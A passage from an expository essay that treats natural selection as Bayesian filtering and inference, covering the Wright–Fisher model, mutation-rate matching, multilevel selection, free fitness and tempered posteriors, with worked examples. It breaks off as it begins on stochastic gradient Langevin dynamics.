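With two bays, filtering takes a few multiplications. When the hidden state is something like the position and speed of an aircraft, an exact calculation is usually impossible. A particle filter approximates it with a collection of guesses, called particles, and each round has three steps:

1. Propagate: move every particle at random, following the assumed rule for how the hidden state changes.
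2. Weight: give every particle a weight equal to the probability of the new observation if that particle were correct.
3. Resample: draw a new collection of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that each particle's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight.

A good guess tends to leave several copies, and a bad one tends to leave none.

To add selection to the Wright–Fisher model, one makes each individual's chance of being copied proportional to its fitness. Suchow and colleagues noted that this turns the model into weighting and resampling. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, made the equivalence part of a broader comparison between learning and evolution. With mutation as the propagation step, the terms correspond as follows:

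| Particle filter | Wright–Fisher model |
|---|---|
| Particle | Individual |
| Guess that the particle represents | Type |
| Random move | Mutation |
| Weight | Fitness |
| Resampling | Random choice of parents |
| Number of particles | Population size |
| Sampling error | Genetic drift |

The last row treats drift, which the replicator equation leaves out, as the error a finite number of particles makes in following the exact filter. Suppose an angler uses ten particles, nine for the north bay and one for the south, and the observation again favours the south by two to one. The exact probability for the south bay is 18.2%. Each of the ten draws picks the southern particle with that probability, so the chance that none of them does is $(9/11)^{10}$, or 13%. The filter then gives the south bay zero probability until a random move puts a particle there. In the same way, a population of ten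 has a 13% chance of losing the line of its only fast-growing individual in one generation. The typical error in the southern share is 12 percentage points with ten particles and 1.2 with a thousand. Over very long periods, drift also gives a population its own stationary distribution, but that is not the sense used here.

The error from approximating the exact filter with a finite population can be much larger when organisms differ in many traits. For a single average, such as mean body length, the error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the population size. *Convergence of replicator-mutator particle systems via bounded Wasserstein distance* (Borghi, 2026) bounds the error in the whole distribution of traits, and this bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ when there are $d\ge 3$ traits. With ten traits, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many individuals. Borghi suggests that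 this may explain why particle filters perform poorly with many variables. The bound also grows faster than exponentially with time, so it guarantees little over long periods. But because genomes can vary in far more than ten ways, the result gives a reason to doubt that a large population must be close to the exact filter.

The match extends to ancestry. The particles' lines of descent merge when traced back through many rounds of resampling, because some particles leave several copies and others none. Brown, Jenkins and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of particle filters, the family tree approaches the Kingman coalescent as the number of particles grows, once time is rescaled. The Kingman coalescent is the standard model in population genetics of how ancestral lines merge. Lindsten (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo methods*, presents the merging as a practical problem called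 path degeneracy. When all the surviving particles descend from a few early ones, they provide little information about where the hidden state was long ago. The correspondence lets statisticians use a known biological model to understand how their algorithms perform.

### Do mutation rates match the environment?

Czégel and colleagues (2022) take these equivalences to suggest that the shares of types optimally encode the regularities of a changing environment and so predict future environments. But a filter is optimal only if its transition probabilities are right. An angler who thinks the fish move every other night, when they move one night in twenty, will make poor forecasts. The suggestion therefore holds only if mutation happens about as often as the environment changes and produces the types that the next environment will favour.

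Selection favours exactly this match in one extreme case. Suppose there are two environments, each of which kills every individual of the wrong type, and the environment changes in ten generations out of a hundred. A strain's offspring switch type with probability $m$. In a generation without a change, a fraction $1-m$ of the offspring survive, and in a generation with a change, a fraction $m$. After a hundred generations the strain's size is proportional to

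$$(1-m)^{90}\,m^{10},$$

which is largest at $m=0.1$, the environment's own rate of change. A strain with $m=0.01$ ends up nearly two million times smaller.

The expression is also the probability that a Bayesian who assumes the environment changes at rate $m$ would assign to this series of environments. The fastest-growing strain is therefore the one whose mutation rate best models the environment. Akyıldız had proposed comparing mutation mechanisms by this quantity, though the note gives it as the sum of the mean fitnesses when it should be their product.

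*Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments* (Kussell and Leibler, 2005) studies organisms that switch at random between phenotypes (observable forms) instead of sensing their surroundings. Kussell and Leibler found that the optimal switching rates mimic the statistics of environmental change. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (Yang, Kocher and Dill, 2025) recovers this result only when selection is fast. In one example, type a is suited to state A and type b to state B, and the environment leaves A at a rate of 3 and B at a rate of 1. If the suited type grows at a rate of 1,000 and the other shrinks at the same rate, a should switch to b at a rate of 3, and b to a at a rate of 1. If the growth rates are only plus and minus 1, b should never switch to a.

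The reason is that the environment spends three-quarters of its time in state B, and the wrong type is no longer at much of a disadvantage. During an average stay in state A, type a only doubles relative to type b. In filtering terms, mild selection is weak evidence, and each stay in A tends to end before much evidence has accumulated. More generally, Yang and colleagues show that tracking the environment brings little benefit when it hardly varies or when it changes very quickly.

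These models describe the best switching rates, and the switching need not involve any change in DNA. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three pressures on the mutation rate of DNA. Harmful mutations favour a lower rate, beneficial ones favour a higher rate, and accurate copying takes energy and time. Only the pressure from beneficial mutations favours matching the rate to the pace of environmental change, and most mutations with an effect are harmful.

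The leading explanation for why selection hasn't reduced the mutation rate to almost nothing is the drift-barrier hypothesis, which *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* credits to Lynch. In a small population, a gene variant that slightly raises the mutation rate does too little harm for selection to overcome random drift and remove it. Larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. Across the tree of life, mutation rates vary by three orders of magnitude and do fall as effective population size rises, according to *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*. In that paper's experiment, microbes without one of their DNA repair systems quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so the rates aren't simply at a physical limit. It is less clear whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals.

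It is easier to match the mutation rate to the pace of environmental change when someone sets the rate from outside. In simulations with swarms of 32 predictive models, *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) reports the best results when mutation moved the models about as fast as their environment changed. In theory, selection can also find a good rate. *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments* describes a model in which the strain with the best rate eventually takes over, but the model assumes no recombination. In sexual species, recombination separates a gene that raises the mutation rate from the useful mutations it has caused, so selection favors the gene less.

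The evidence suggests that DNA mutation rates depend more on population size than on how fast environments change. Some microbes that switch phenotype may come close to optimal filtering, but there is no general reason to expect this of other populations. Optimal filtering also requires the right mutations, not just the right overall rate, and which DNA letters get miscopied depends largely on chemistry rather than on which environment is likely to come next.

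### Groups as levels of a hierarchical model

Selection can also act on groups, such as the genes in a cell or the cells in a body. A type that does well within its group may harm the group as a whole. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) treats this as inference in a hierarchical model, where each hypothesis has several parts, including an individual's type and the type of group it belongs to. The share of individuals with a particular combination is the prior, and the fitness of that combination is the likelihood.

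For example, suppose half the individuals live in each of two kinds of group, and cooperators make up 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second:

| Combination | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in a cooperative group | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.533 |
| Cheat in a cooperative group | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.147 |
| Cooperator in a selfish group | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.053 |
| Cheat in a selfish group | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.267 |

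Cheats outgrow cooperators in both kinds of group, but cooperators still rise from 50% to 59% of the whole population because most of them live in fast-growing groups. Bayesian updating gives the same result if we update the probabilities of the four combinations of group and type, then add the two that contain cooperators. If a group fully determines the fitness of its members, as a body largely does for its cells, then in Bayesian terms the likelihood depends only on the group.

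This much follows from the replicator equation, since the four combinations are four types. A more ambitious claim is about evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit. Bayesians compare two models by their marginal likelihoods, the counterpart of mean fitness, which is 1.5 in the example. Czégel and colleagues (2019) therefore argue that forming a new level when it raises the units' mean fitness amounts to choosing the better-supported model.

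Multiplying the fitness of every type in a population by the same factor does not change the types' shares, but it does change how that population's structure compares with another. Bayesian model comparison guards against needless complexity because each model's probabilities over all possible data must sum to one. Fitness has no fixed total, so a new kind of group could raise its members' fitness in every environment at once, and its higher mean fitness would not show that it is a better model. Selection also does not always raise mean fitness, as the success of the cheats within each group illustrates.

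Czégel and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels, and the types at each level, have to be specified before the updating starts, and that the model doesn't explain how a group acquires an identity of its own. They leave temporary groups, which form and then dissolve back into the population, for later work. *From Bayes to Darwin* (Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the question of origins from the other direction. In its computational model, groups are selected for accurate Bayesian inference, and Darwinian evolution emerges among the units inside them. This is evidence that evolution can be a useful way to carry out inference when selection favors accurate inference, though in nature selection favors it only as far as it helps organisms reproduce.

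### Mutation as a natural experiment

Iacovacci offers a different account of what mutation contributes. When a microbe produces a mutant offspring, the two have almost the same genome and live in the same surroundings, so the parent's fitness indicates what the offspring's would have been without the mutation. The parent is like the control in a clinical trial, and the mutant is like the treated patient. The difference in their fitness estimates the mutation's causal effect, and averaging over many such pairs makes the estimate more reliable.

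This comparison is valid only if mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, and if a mutation in one individual doesn't change the fitness of others. Iacovacci therefore limits the theory to haploid, asexual organisms, which have one copy of each gene and one parent, in a static environment. The main theorem also requires each type to have a constant fitness. It splits the change in mean fitness over one generation into two terms:

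$$\Delta\bar w=\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb E[w\,\tau]}{\bar w}}_{\text{mutation}}.$$

The selection term depends on the variance of fitness among the parents. In the mutation term, $\tau$ is the average fitness of a type's offspring minus the fitness of the type, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all parents.

For the bacteria with 10% of type B and a 5% mutation rate, the selection term is 0.082 and the mutation term is 0.032, which together raise mean fitness from 1.1 to 1.214. Mutation helps here because most parents are type A, and type A's mutants are fitter than their parents. Once B has levelled off at 91%, most mutants are less fit than their parents. The selection term is then 0.045 and the mutation term is −0.045, so mean fitness stops changing.

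The formula needs no causal assumptions, because it is a case of the Price equation, a general accounting identity for evolutionary change. Iacovacci needs the assumptions to interpret the second term as the effect of mutations. That interpretation is reasonable, and biologists could estimate the term from matched parents and offspring. But Iacovacci is wrong to say that the decomposition also yields the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type, as the point at which the two terms cancel. They cancel at every equilibrium, including the one at a mutation rate of 5%, so their cancellation can't identify a threshold.

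It is also doubtful that selection carries out the inference. Iacovacci describes selection as retaining mutations that are not harmful, but a mutant competes with the whole population, not just its parent. If a type B parent with fitness 2 has a mutant offspring with fitness 1.8, the mutation is harmful, but in a population with a mean fitness of 1.1 the mutant's line will still grow in share at first. A biologist comparing parent and offspring would see the harm at once, whereas selection removes the mutant's line only after type B is common enough to push mean fitness above 1.8.

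Mutation alone doesn't rule out the Bayesian reading. Iacovacci argues that the reading breaks down when mutation is added, which is correct for Bayes' rule applied to fixed hypotheses. But the filtering result shows that each generation is still a Bayesian calculation, about a state that may change. Iacovacci's own derivation splits the generation into a Bayesian update and a random transition, and every Bayesian filter includes such a transition.

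The assumption of a static environment is a more serious problem for that reading. An angler who knew that the fish never moved would set the probability of a move to zero and become ever more certain of where they were. A population in a constant environment keeps mutating, which is like allowing every night for a move that never happens, so type B stalls at 91%. The equations still describe a filter, but one with the wrong model of the world. Without mutation, B would approach 100% if it were present from the start. If it were absent, the population would need mutation to find it, but the prediction step of a filter is not meant to search for better types.

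## Free fitness: the long-run distribution of an evolving population

Drift makes a finite population an inexact filter from one generation to the next, but over very long periods its effect is regular. Even in a constant environment, a small population doesn't keep the fittest type forever, because a slightly less fit type occasionally takes over by chance. The population keeps changing, but the proportions of time it spends with each type can settle into a stationary distribution, like that of the bead in the laser trap. If mutation is rare and reversible, this distribution has the form of a tempered posterior.

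The population geneticist Sewall Wright derived the first formula of this kind in the 1930s. It concerns a gene with two variants (alleles) in a population of $N$ diploid organisms, which each carry two copies of the gene. Selection weights the long-run probability of each allele frequency by $\bar W^{2N}$, where $\bar W$ is the population's mean fitness at that frequency. In a population of 50, a 1% rise in mean fitness makes a frequency 2.7 times as probable, other things being equal. In *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, de Vladar and Barton (2011) compare this with the Boltzmann formula, with log mean fitness in place of minus the energy and $1/2N$ in place of the temperature.

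Iwasa (1988), in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*, defined free fitness, a quantity that rises until a model of evolution reaches its stationary distribution. The result covers any Markov process (a random process whose next step depends only on its present state) that gives every state some probability in the long run. According to de Vladar and Barton, physicists rediscovered it twice, decades later, because physics and evolutionary biology lacked a common language. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out the mathematically simplest case, in which mutation is rare. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, returned to Wright's setting, in which several alleles can coexist, and extended the theory to traits that depend on many genes.

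### How one genotype replaces another

A genotype is the DNA sequence that an organism carries, or the part of it under study. Suppose mutation is so rare that each mutant's descendants either die out or take over the whole population before the next mutation occurs. Biologists call the takeover "fixation" and the resulting change of genotype a "substitution". Under this assumption, the population nearly always has a single genotype, so its history is a sequence of genotypes.

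For a stretch of $L$ DNA letters, this requires a mutation rate per letter, $u$, far below $1/(LN\ln N)$. Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, explain that the time between new mutations must be much longer than the time a mutation takes to spread through the population or disappear. New mutations arise about every $1/(LNu)$ generations, and each spreads or disappears by chance in about $\ln N$ generations on average, since most disappear quickly. With 1,000 individuals and ten letters, the limit is about 14 mutations per million copies of a letter.

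In the Moran model, which replaces one individual at a time, there is an exact formula for the probability that a single mutant of genotype $j$ takes over a population of genotype $i$:

$$\pi(i\to j)=\frac{1-f_i/f_j}{1-(f_i/f_j)^N}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fitness of genotype $i$, written $w_i$ in the earlier sections. In a population of 100, a mutant that is 1% fitter has a 1.57% chance of taking over. An equally fit mutant has a 1% chance, like every other individual. If the whole population already has the fitter genotype, a mutant that reverts to the old one has a 0.59% chance. Selection changes these probabilities, but random loss still eliminates most mutants of all three kinds.

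Dividing the formula by its counterpart for the reverse mutation leaves a simple power:

$$\frac{\pi(i\to j)}{\pi(j\to i)}=\left(\frac{f_j}{f_i}\right)^{N-1}.$$

For the 1% advantage, this ratio is 2.7 in a population of 100 and about 20,750 in a population of 1,000.

Mutation may also produce some genotypes more often than others. Let $\mu_{ij}$ be the rate at which $i$ mutates to $j$, and let $P_0$ be the stationary distribution that would result if all genotypes were equally fit. The derivation assumes that mutation by itself satisfies detailed balance, so that $P_0(i)\,\mu_{ij}=P_0(j)\,\mu_{ji}$. A uniform population of $i$ produces mutants of type $j$ at the rate $N\mu_{ij}$, and each takes over with probability $\pi(i\to j)$. Detailed balance with selection therefore requires

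$$P(i)\,N\mu_{ij}\,\pi(i\to j)=P(j)\,N\mu_{ji}\,\pi(j\to i).$$

Rearranging this, and using the two previous equations, gives

$$\frac{P(j)}{P(i)}=\frac{P_0(j)}{P_0(i)}\left(\frac{f_j}{f_i}\right)^{N-1}.$$

One distribution satisfies this for every pair of genotypes:

$$P(i)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(i)\,f_i^{\,\nu},\qquad \nu=N-1,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The result doesn't depend on the details of the Moran model. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, prove that detailed balance forces the ratio of fixation probabilities to be a power of the fitness ratio. Under detailed balance, if genotype B is favoured over A by one factor and C over B by another, then C must be favoured over A by their product. Only a power of the fitness ratio has this property for all fitnesses. The Wright–Fisher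 model doesn't satisfy detailed balance exactly, but the law is still a good approximation, with $\nu=2(N-1)$ for haploid organisms. This exponent is twice the Moran model's because the Wright–Fisher model has half as much drift per generation. The approximation gets worse when selection is strong, but Manhart and colleagues show that strong selection has little influence on the stationary distribution.

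This process closely resembles the Metropolis rule, as de Vladar and Barton point out. Mutation proposes a new genotype, and fixation accepts it. However, the Metropolis rule accepts every improvement, whereas a population of 100 loses more than 98% of mutants with a 1% advantage. This makes evolution a much slower sampler but doesn't change the stationary distribution, which depends only on the ratio of the acceptance probabilities in the two directions between any pair of genotypes.

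### Few fit genotypes against many less fit ones

Suppose 1,000 genotypes have fitness 1.00 and another 10 have fitness 1.01, and every genotype mutates to every other at the same rate. Without selection, the population would spend equal time with each genotype, so the odds of finding it in the fitter group would be 10 to 1,000. Selection multiplies these odds by $1.01^\nu$:

| $\nu$ | Odds of the fitter group | Share of time in the fitter group |
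|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| 463 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 999 | 208 | 99.5% |

The fitness advantage is the same in each row. In the smallest population, it makes each fitter genotype 2.7 times as probable as each less fit one, but the less fit genotypes are a hundred times as numerous. The two groups are equally probable when $1.01^\nu=100$, at about $\nu=463$.

Free fitness measures this trade-off. For any distribution $p$ over genotypes, it is

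$$G(p)=\sum_i p_i\ln f_i-\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{P_0(i)}.$$

The first term is mean log fitness. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,P_0)$, and its negative acts as an entropy. This entropy reaches its maximum of zero when the genotypes are distributed as they would be under mutation alone, and it falls as the distribution concentrates on a few genotypes. Dividing by $\nu$ makes the entropy matter less in larger populations.

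In the example, a distribution spread evenly over only the ten fitter genotypes has a mean log fitness of 0.00995 and a divergence from $P_0$ of $\ln 101$, or 4.62. At $\nu=99$ the entropy term subtracts 0.0466, leaving a free fitness of $-0.037$. At $\nu=999$ it subtracts only 0.0046, leaving $+0.005$. The distribution from mutation alone has a free fitness of 0.0001 in both cases, so concentrating on the fitter group raises free fitness in the larger population and lowers it in the smaller one.

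To find the distribution with the highest free fitness, one can substitute $f_i^\nu=Z\,P(i)/P_0(i)$ into the definition, which turns it into

$$G(p)=\frac{1}{\nu}\Big[\ln Z-D(p\,\|\,P)\Big].$$

Free fitness is highest when the divergence is zero, so its only maximum is at $p=P$, the stationary distribution derived above. In a Markov process, the divergence from the stationary distribution never increases with time, so free fitness never falls, which is Iwasa's result for this case. The theorem applies to the probability distribution for a population's genotype, or to a large collection of separate populations. The fitness of any one population can still fall.

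The entropy term can keep populations well below the highest available fitness. Barton and Coe illustrate this with a model of genetic redundancy, where many combinations of alleles produce the same trait. Populations tend towards trait values that many combinations can produce, even when another value is fitter. Barton and Coe's version of free fitness has a separate term for mutation, and their theory requires two entropies: one for how widely the allele frequencies are spread, and another for how many sets of frequencies fit the observed traits. The two entropies converge when a trait depends on so many alleles that it stays close to its expected value.

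### A posterior over a population's history

In Bayesian terms, $P_0$ is the prior, fitness is the likelihood, and $\nu$ is the power to which the likelihood is raised. In the lamp example, a power of 2 acted like a second piece of evidence. Similarly, a population with $\nu=999$ is distributed like the beliefs of someone who has seen the same evidence 999 times. As with the replicator equation, the formula doesn't identify what that evidence is. The power depends on the population's size, so if the size is constant, the power doesn't grow however many generations pass.

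An infinite population without mutation has a similar formula but behaves differently. If its initial shares are $P_0$, its shares after $t$ generations of selection are proportional to $P_0(i)f_i^{\,t}$. In the example, the fitter group makes up 2.6% of the population after 99 generations and 99.5% after 999. These percentages are the same as in the table, but here they describe the members of one population at one moment, and the fitter group's share keeps rising towards 100%.

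In the finite population with $\nu=99$, the 2.6% is a proportion of time. At almost any moment, all 100 members have the same genotype, so sequencing every one of them would reveal none of the other 1,009. The posterior describes the population's history and cannot be found in any single individual or generation.

The distribution depends only on the product $\nu\ln f_i$, so it also cannot be used alone to separate the power $\nu$ from the likelihood $f_i$. A 1% advantage at $\nu=99$ produces almost the same odds as a 0.1% advantage at $\nu=990$. Estimating fitness therefore requires separate information about population size.

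### As many steps down as up

Detailed balance means that, at the stationary distribution, substitutions from $i$ to $j$ are as common as those from $j$ to $i$. Each step up in fitness is therefore matched by a step down of the same size, so beneficial and harmful substitutions are equally frequent, as Sella and Hirsh show. This contradicted an established view in genetics, the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution developed by Tomoko Ohta, which held that most substitutions are slightly harmful. If so, organisms should steadily deteriorate unless something offsets the harm, and one suggestion was that an occasional large improvement makes up for many small losses.

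This can seem surprising, because harmful mutations are more common than beneficial ones in a well-adapted population and less likely to spread. In the example with $\nu=99$, a population in the fitter group can mutate to 1,000 less fit genotypes, while one in the less fit group can mutate to only 10 fitter ones. Each harmful mutant is 2.7 times less likely to take over than a beneficial one, so a population leaves the fitter group about 37 times as fast as it leaves the less fit group. But it also spends 37 times as long in the less fit group, so it moves up as often as it moves down.

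The result limits what biologists can assume about how harmful or beneficial new mutations are. Many models had started from a chosen distribution of these effects. In Sella and Hirsh's theory, the distribution depends on the population's current genotype, which itself results from the mutation, drift and selection that the model is supposed to explain.

### Inferring fitness from yeast DNA

The stationary law also works in reverse, like the histogram that reveals the shape of a laser trap. Taking logarithms gives

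$$\nu\ln f_i=\ln\frac{P(i)}{P_0(i)}+\ln Z.$$

If a kind of sequence is twenty times as common as mutation alone would make it, its $\nu\ln f$ is about 3 higher than that of a sequence that is as common as mutation alone would make it.

Haldane and colleagues applied this to baker's yeast. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA, usually 5 to 25 letters long. One transcription factor can have many binding sites in a genome, and they treated these sites as separate draws from the same long-run distribution. For 12 transcription factors, they inferred how fitness depends on binding strength by comparing the binding strengths of the actual sites with those that mutation alone would produce.

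The inferred curves broadly matched a simple physical model in which a site contributes more to fitness when the protein is bound to it than when the site is empty. The best-fitting temperature sometimes differed from the physical temperature, which suggested that selection was acting on more than the physics of binding. Haldane and colleagues also found no clear difference between the binding sites of essential genes and those of other genes. This supports treating all the sites for one transcription factor as draws from the same distribution.

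Yeast only just meets the conditions, however. It has an estimated mutation rate of 0.22 per billion letters copied and an estimated effective population size of about 10 million. For a ten-letter site, this mutation rate is roughly a third of the limit, but the theory requires it to be far below it. Observed variation is more reassuring, since it implies that only about 1% of such sites should differ between members of a population. Reaching the stationary distribution would take about 5 billion generations, or some 2 million years, several times less than the time since the most recent split between yeast species.

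A newer application uses free fitness to count genotypes. In an additive landscape, each position in a sequence contributes separately to fitness. If every wrong letter in a ten-letter DNA sequence lowers fitness by the same amount, one sequence has no wrong letters, 30 have one and 405 have two. In realistic landscapes these amounts differ, and simple counting becomes impossible. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (Kinney, 2026) studies a 75-letter stretch of bacterial DNA, which has about $10^{45}$ possible sequences.

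Kinney weights every sequence by $f^\beta$, where $\beta$ corresponds to $\nu$, and defines the free fitness as the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Apart from a constant, this is $\nu$ times the maximum of $G$. Because the positions contribute separately, the sum over all sequences is a product of 75 short sums. Kinney then chooses $\beta$ so that the average log fitness equals the level of interest, and uses the free fitness to calculate how many sequences lie near that level.

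The number of sequences rises very quickly just below the peak and then more slowly, so the peak is broad and rounded. In the long run, a population can therefore gain a lot of entropy by giving up a little fitness, which is also why populations are drawn to flat regions of a landscape. Kinney's formula for the region near the peak held over roughly a quarter to a third of the fitness range, both in simulations and in landscapes inferred from experiments on the bacterial DNA and on part of a protein. The usual bell-curve approximation is wrong in this region by many orders of magnitude.

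### Where the law fails

When mutation is frequent, the population is no longer nearly uniform. Haldane and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 with ten-letter sites and used the law to infer fitness. They recovered the correct values at low mutation rates but overestimated the fitness of weakly binding sites at higher rates. At very high rates, the distribution approached $P_0$ because most members were new mutants that selection had not yet acted on.

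Irreversible mutation causes a different problem. Suppose three genotypes mutate only in a circle, from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, always at the same rate. With mutation alone, the population would spend a third of its time at each. If A is 1% fitter than the other two in a Moran population of 100, the fixation probabilities for the three steps are 0.59%, 1% and 1.57%. The population waits longest where the next step is least likely, so it spends 51% of its time at A, 30% at B and 19% at C. But B and C have the same prior and the same fitness, so any posterior, tempered or not, would give them equal probabilities.

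Many standard models of mutation are reversible, but real mutation need not be. De Vladar and Barton cite evidence of departures from detailed balance, such as changes over time in a genome's proportion of the letters G and C. Wright's formula is further restricted because detailed balance generally fails when a gene has more than two alleles, when fitness depends on the frequencies of the types, or when recombination or migration is about as strong as selection.

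In a changing environment, there is no fixed fitness to put into the formula. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, therefore track fitness flux, the selective advantage of a genotype multiplied by the rate at which its frequency changes. Over a complete substitution, the flux adds up to the advantage of the new genotype over the old one. In a constant environment, the total over a longer history is the fitness at the end minus the fitness at the start. For example, in one experiment on antibiotic resistance, bacteria could acquire five mutations in 120 different orders, and every order would have the same total flux if the conditions stayed the same.

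Suppose instead that A has a 1% advantage in warm periods, B has the same advantage in cold periods, and the favoured type takes over after every change. Each substitution adds about 0.01 to the total flux, which grows without limit as the changes continue. The population is still no fitter after a hundred changes than at the start, because each change removes the benefit of the previous adaptation.

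Mustonen and Lässig prove that the average total flux $\langle\Phi\rangle$ satisfies

$$N\langle\Phi\rangle\ \ge\ \Delta H,$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in the distribution's divergence from $P_0$. The proof allows selection to change in any way, but it assumes that mutation and drift have an equilibrium without selection. If the distribution is stationary, $\Delta H$ is zero, so the average flux cannot be negative. It is zero under detailed balance and positive in a stationary state without it. The equality that Sella and Hirsh found is thus a sign of equilibrium, and a continuing surplus of beneficial changes is a sign that selection keeps changing. Mustonen and Lässig report that genomic data from fruit flies agree with their theory, and they suspect that equilibrium may be the exception in nature.

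The average flux can also be temporarily negative, notably when a population shrinks. If the population in the earlier example shrank from $\nu=999$ to $\nu=99$, it would eventually spend only 2.6% of its time in the fitter group, down from nearly all of it. Harmful substitutions would outnumber beneficial ones until the population reached the new equilibrium.

### An exact posterior for mixed populations

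*Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins, 2023) describes a model in which a population's long-run distribution exactly matches a posterior, even when individuals differ and mutation is frequent. Metropolis–Hastings generalizes the Metropolis rule by allowing some moves to be proposed more often than their reverses.

In the model, a population consists of $N$ haploid genomes, and each position in a genome is either 0 or 1. A genome's fitness is its expected lifetime. When a genome dies, a new one replaces it at once. At each position, the new genome usually copies a randomly chosen survivor, with a separate choice for every position, and occasionally receives a mutation instead. A newborn can therefore have as many parents as there are survivors. The stationary probability of a whole population $X$ is

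$$P(X)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_b(X)\prod_{k=1}^{N}f(g_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the $k$th genome and $P_b$ is the distribution that breeding and mutation would produce without selection.

The smallest case has two genomes with one position each. Suppose a newborn copies the survivor 90% of the time and otherwise receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Without selection, both genomes are 1 with probability 47.5%, both are 0 with probability 47.5%, and they differ with probability 5%. If a genome with a 1 lives twice as long on average as a genome with a 0, the products of the two genomes' fitnesses in these three cases are 4, 1 and 2. Multiplying each probability by its product and rescaling so that they sum to 100% gives the probabilities with selection, which are 77%, 19% and 4%.

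Poulton and colleagues recognised the formula as the posterior of a Bayesian model that statisticians already use to infer hidden attributes of data. The prior comes from breeding, and the likelihood is the product of the fitnesses. For a uniform population, the likelihood is $f^N$, which is close to the $f^{N-1}$ of the ordinary Moran model. The extra factor of $f$ arises because fitter genomes live longer in this model, so a population of them produces mutants more slowly.

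Simulating the evolving population is a valid way to sample from the posterior, so the match is more than a resemblance. But the model had to be carefully designed to produce it. With the usual two parents, models of selection on many genes generally don't satisfy detailed balance. The likelihood also corresponds to a dataset in which every observation is the same. And if the mutation rate stays fixed as the population grows, the prior becomes stronger, whereas a Bayesian's prior doesn't depend on how much data there will be. Poulton and colleagues therefore describe the identity as exact but give the model an entirely non-Bayesian interpretation.

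### Is population size a temperature?

Because $1/\nu$ appears where physics has temperature, small populations are "hot" and large ones "cold". Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life*, point out that this identification depends on rare, independent mutations in a constant environment. They define a broader biological temperature as the amount of randomness in the whole evolutionary process. This is useful because $1/\nu$ doesn't capture the effect of mutation. In the earlier bacterial example, a mutation rate of 5% kept the better type at 91% even in an infinite population, where there is no drift and $1/\nu$ would be zero.

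The broader definition loses some predictive power, though. Vanchurin and colleagues introduce their temperature through a condition that fixes the average loss, their measure of how badly organisms fit their environment. A temperature chosen to match an observed average doesn't by itself predict anything, but in the Moran model, population size determines $\nu$ before the distribution is observed. The same issue arises for SGD, where the learning rate and batch size play the role of temperature.

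Jodoin (2014), in *Génétique des populations et mécanique statistique*, objects to the physical analogy more generally. A formal likeness explains nothing unless the two cases are alike in the relevant respects. Physicists can rely on the conservation of energy and on the fact that bodies in contact reach thermal equilibrium. Population genetics has no counterpart of either, and Jodoin argues that Sella and Hirsh, and Barton and Coe, therefore borrow a form of explanation without the assumptions that support it.

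Barton and Coe had already conceded that mean fitness isn't conserved and that two populations in contact don't tend towards the same size. They attributed the analogy to general properties of Markov processes, and the derivation for rare mutation supports this. It uses fixation probabilities and reversible mutation, without a conserved quantity. It also allows genotypes to have unequal probabilities before selection, because $P_0$ can have any shape that reversible mutation produces. It therefore avoids the assumption of equal probabilities, which Jodoin considers another unsupported borrowing. "Temperature" and "entropy" are then convenient names for parts of a formula that biologists could have derived without physics.

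Jodoin also doubts that evolution is a Markov process, since history matters in biology. A Markov process does allow history to matter through the present genotype, which results from earlier accidents and often affects which mutations are useful. It doesn't allow the past to affect the future in other ways, such as through lasting changes that organisms have made to their surroundings, unless the model's description of the present includes those surroundings.

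The derivation cannot resolve Jodoin's point about equilibrium. Nobody has watched a population reach its stationary distribution over genotypes the way one can watch a cup of coffee cool to room temperature. A ten-letter site has about a million possible sequences, and yeast would need about 2 million years to reach equilibrium there. A gene of 1,000 letters has about $10^{602}$ possible sequences, and no population could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Mustonen and Lässig accept that such a distribution can never be sampled in full and test their theory on simpler quantities that biologists can measure. The claim that real populations sample from a tempered posterior is therefore most credible for short sequences that occur many times in a genome, such as the binding sites in yeast.

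## SGD with a constant learning rate as a sampler near a minimum

An evolving population matches a tempered posterior only if its mutation and drift happen to have the right properties, but a statistician can design a training process to match one. The Metropolis rule does this in principle, but it takes a lot of computation because every proposed move requires the likelihood of the whole dataset. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) showed how to sample from a posterior with small batches by adding noise to SGD. Mandt and colleagues later claimed that even without added noise, SGD has a stationary distribution near a minimum, and that a suitable learning rate makes this distribution resemble the posterior.

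### Adding noise to the gradient

Welling and Teh's method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), updates the parameters by

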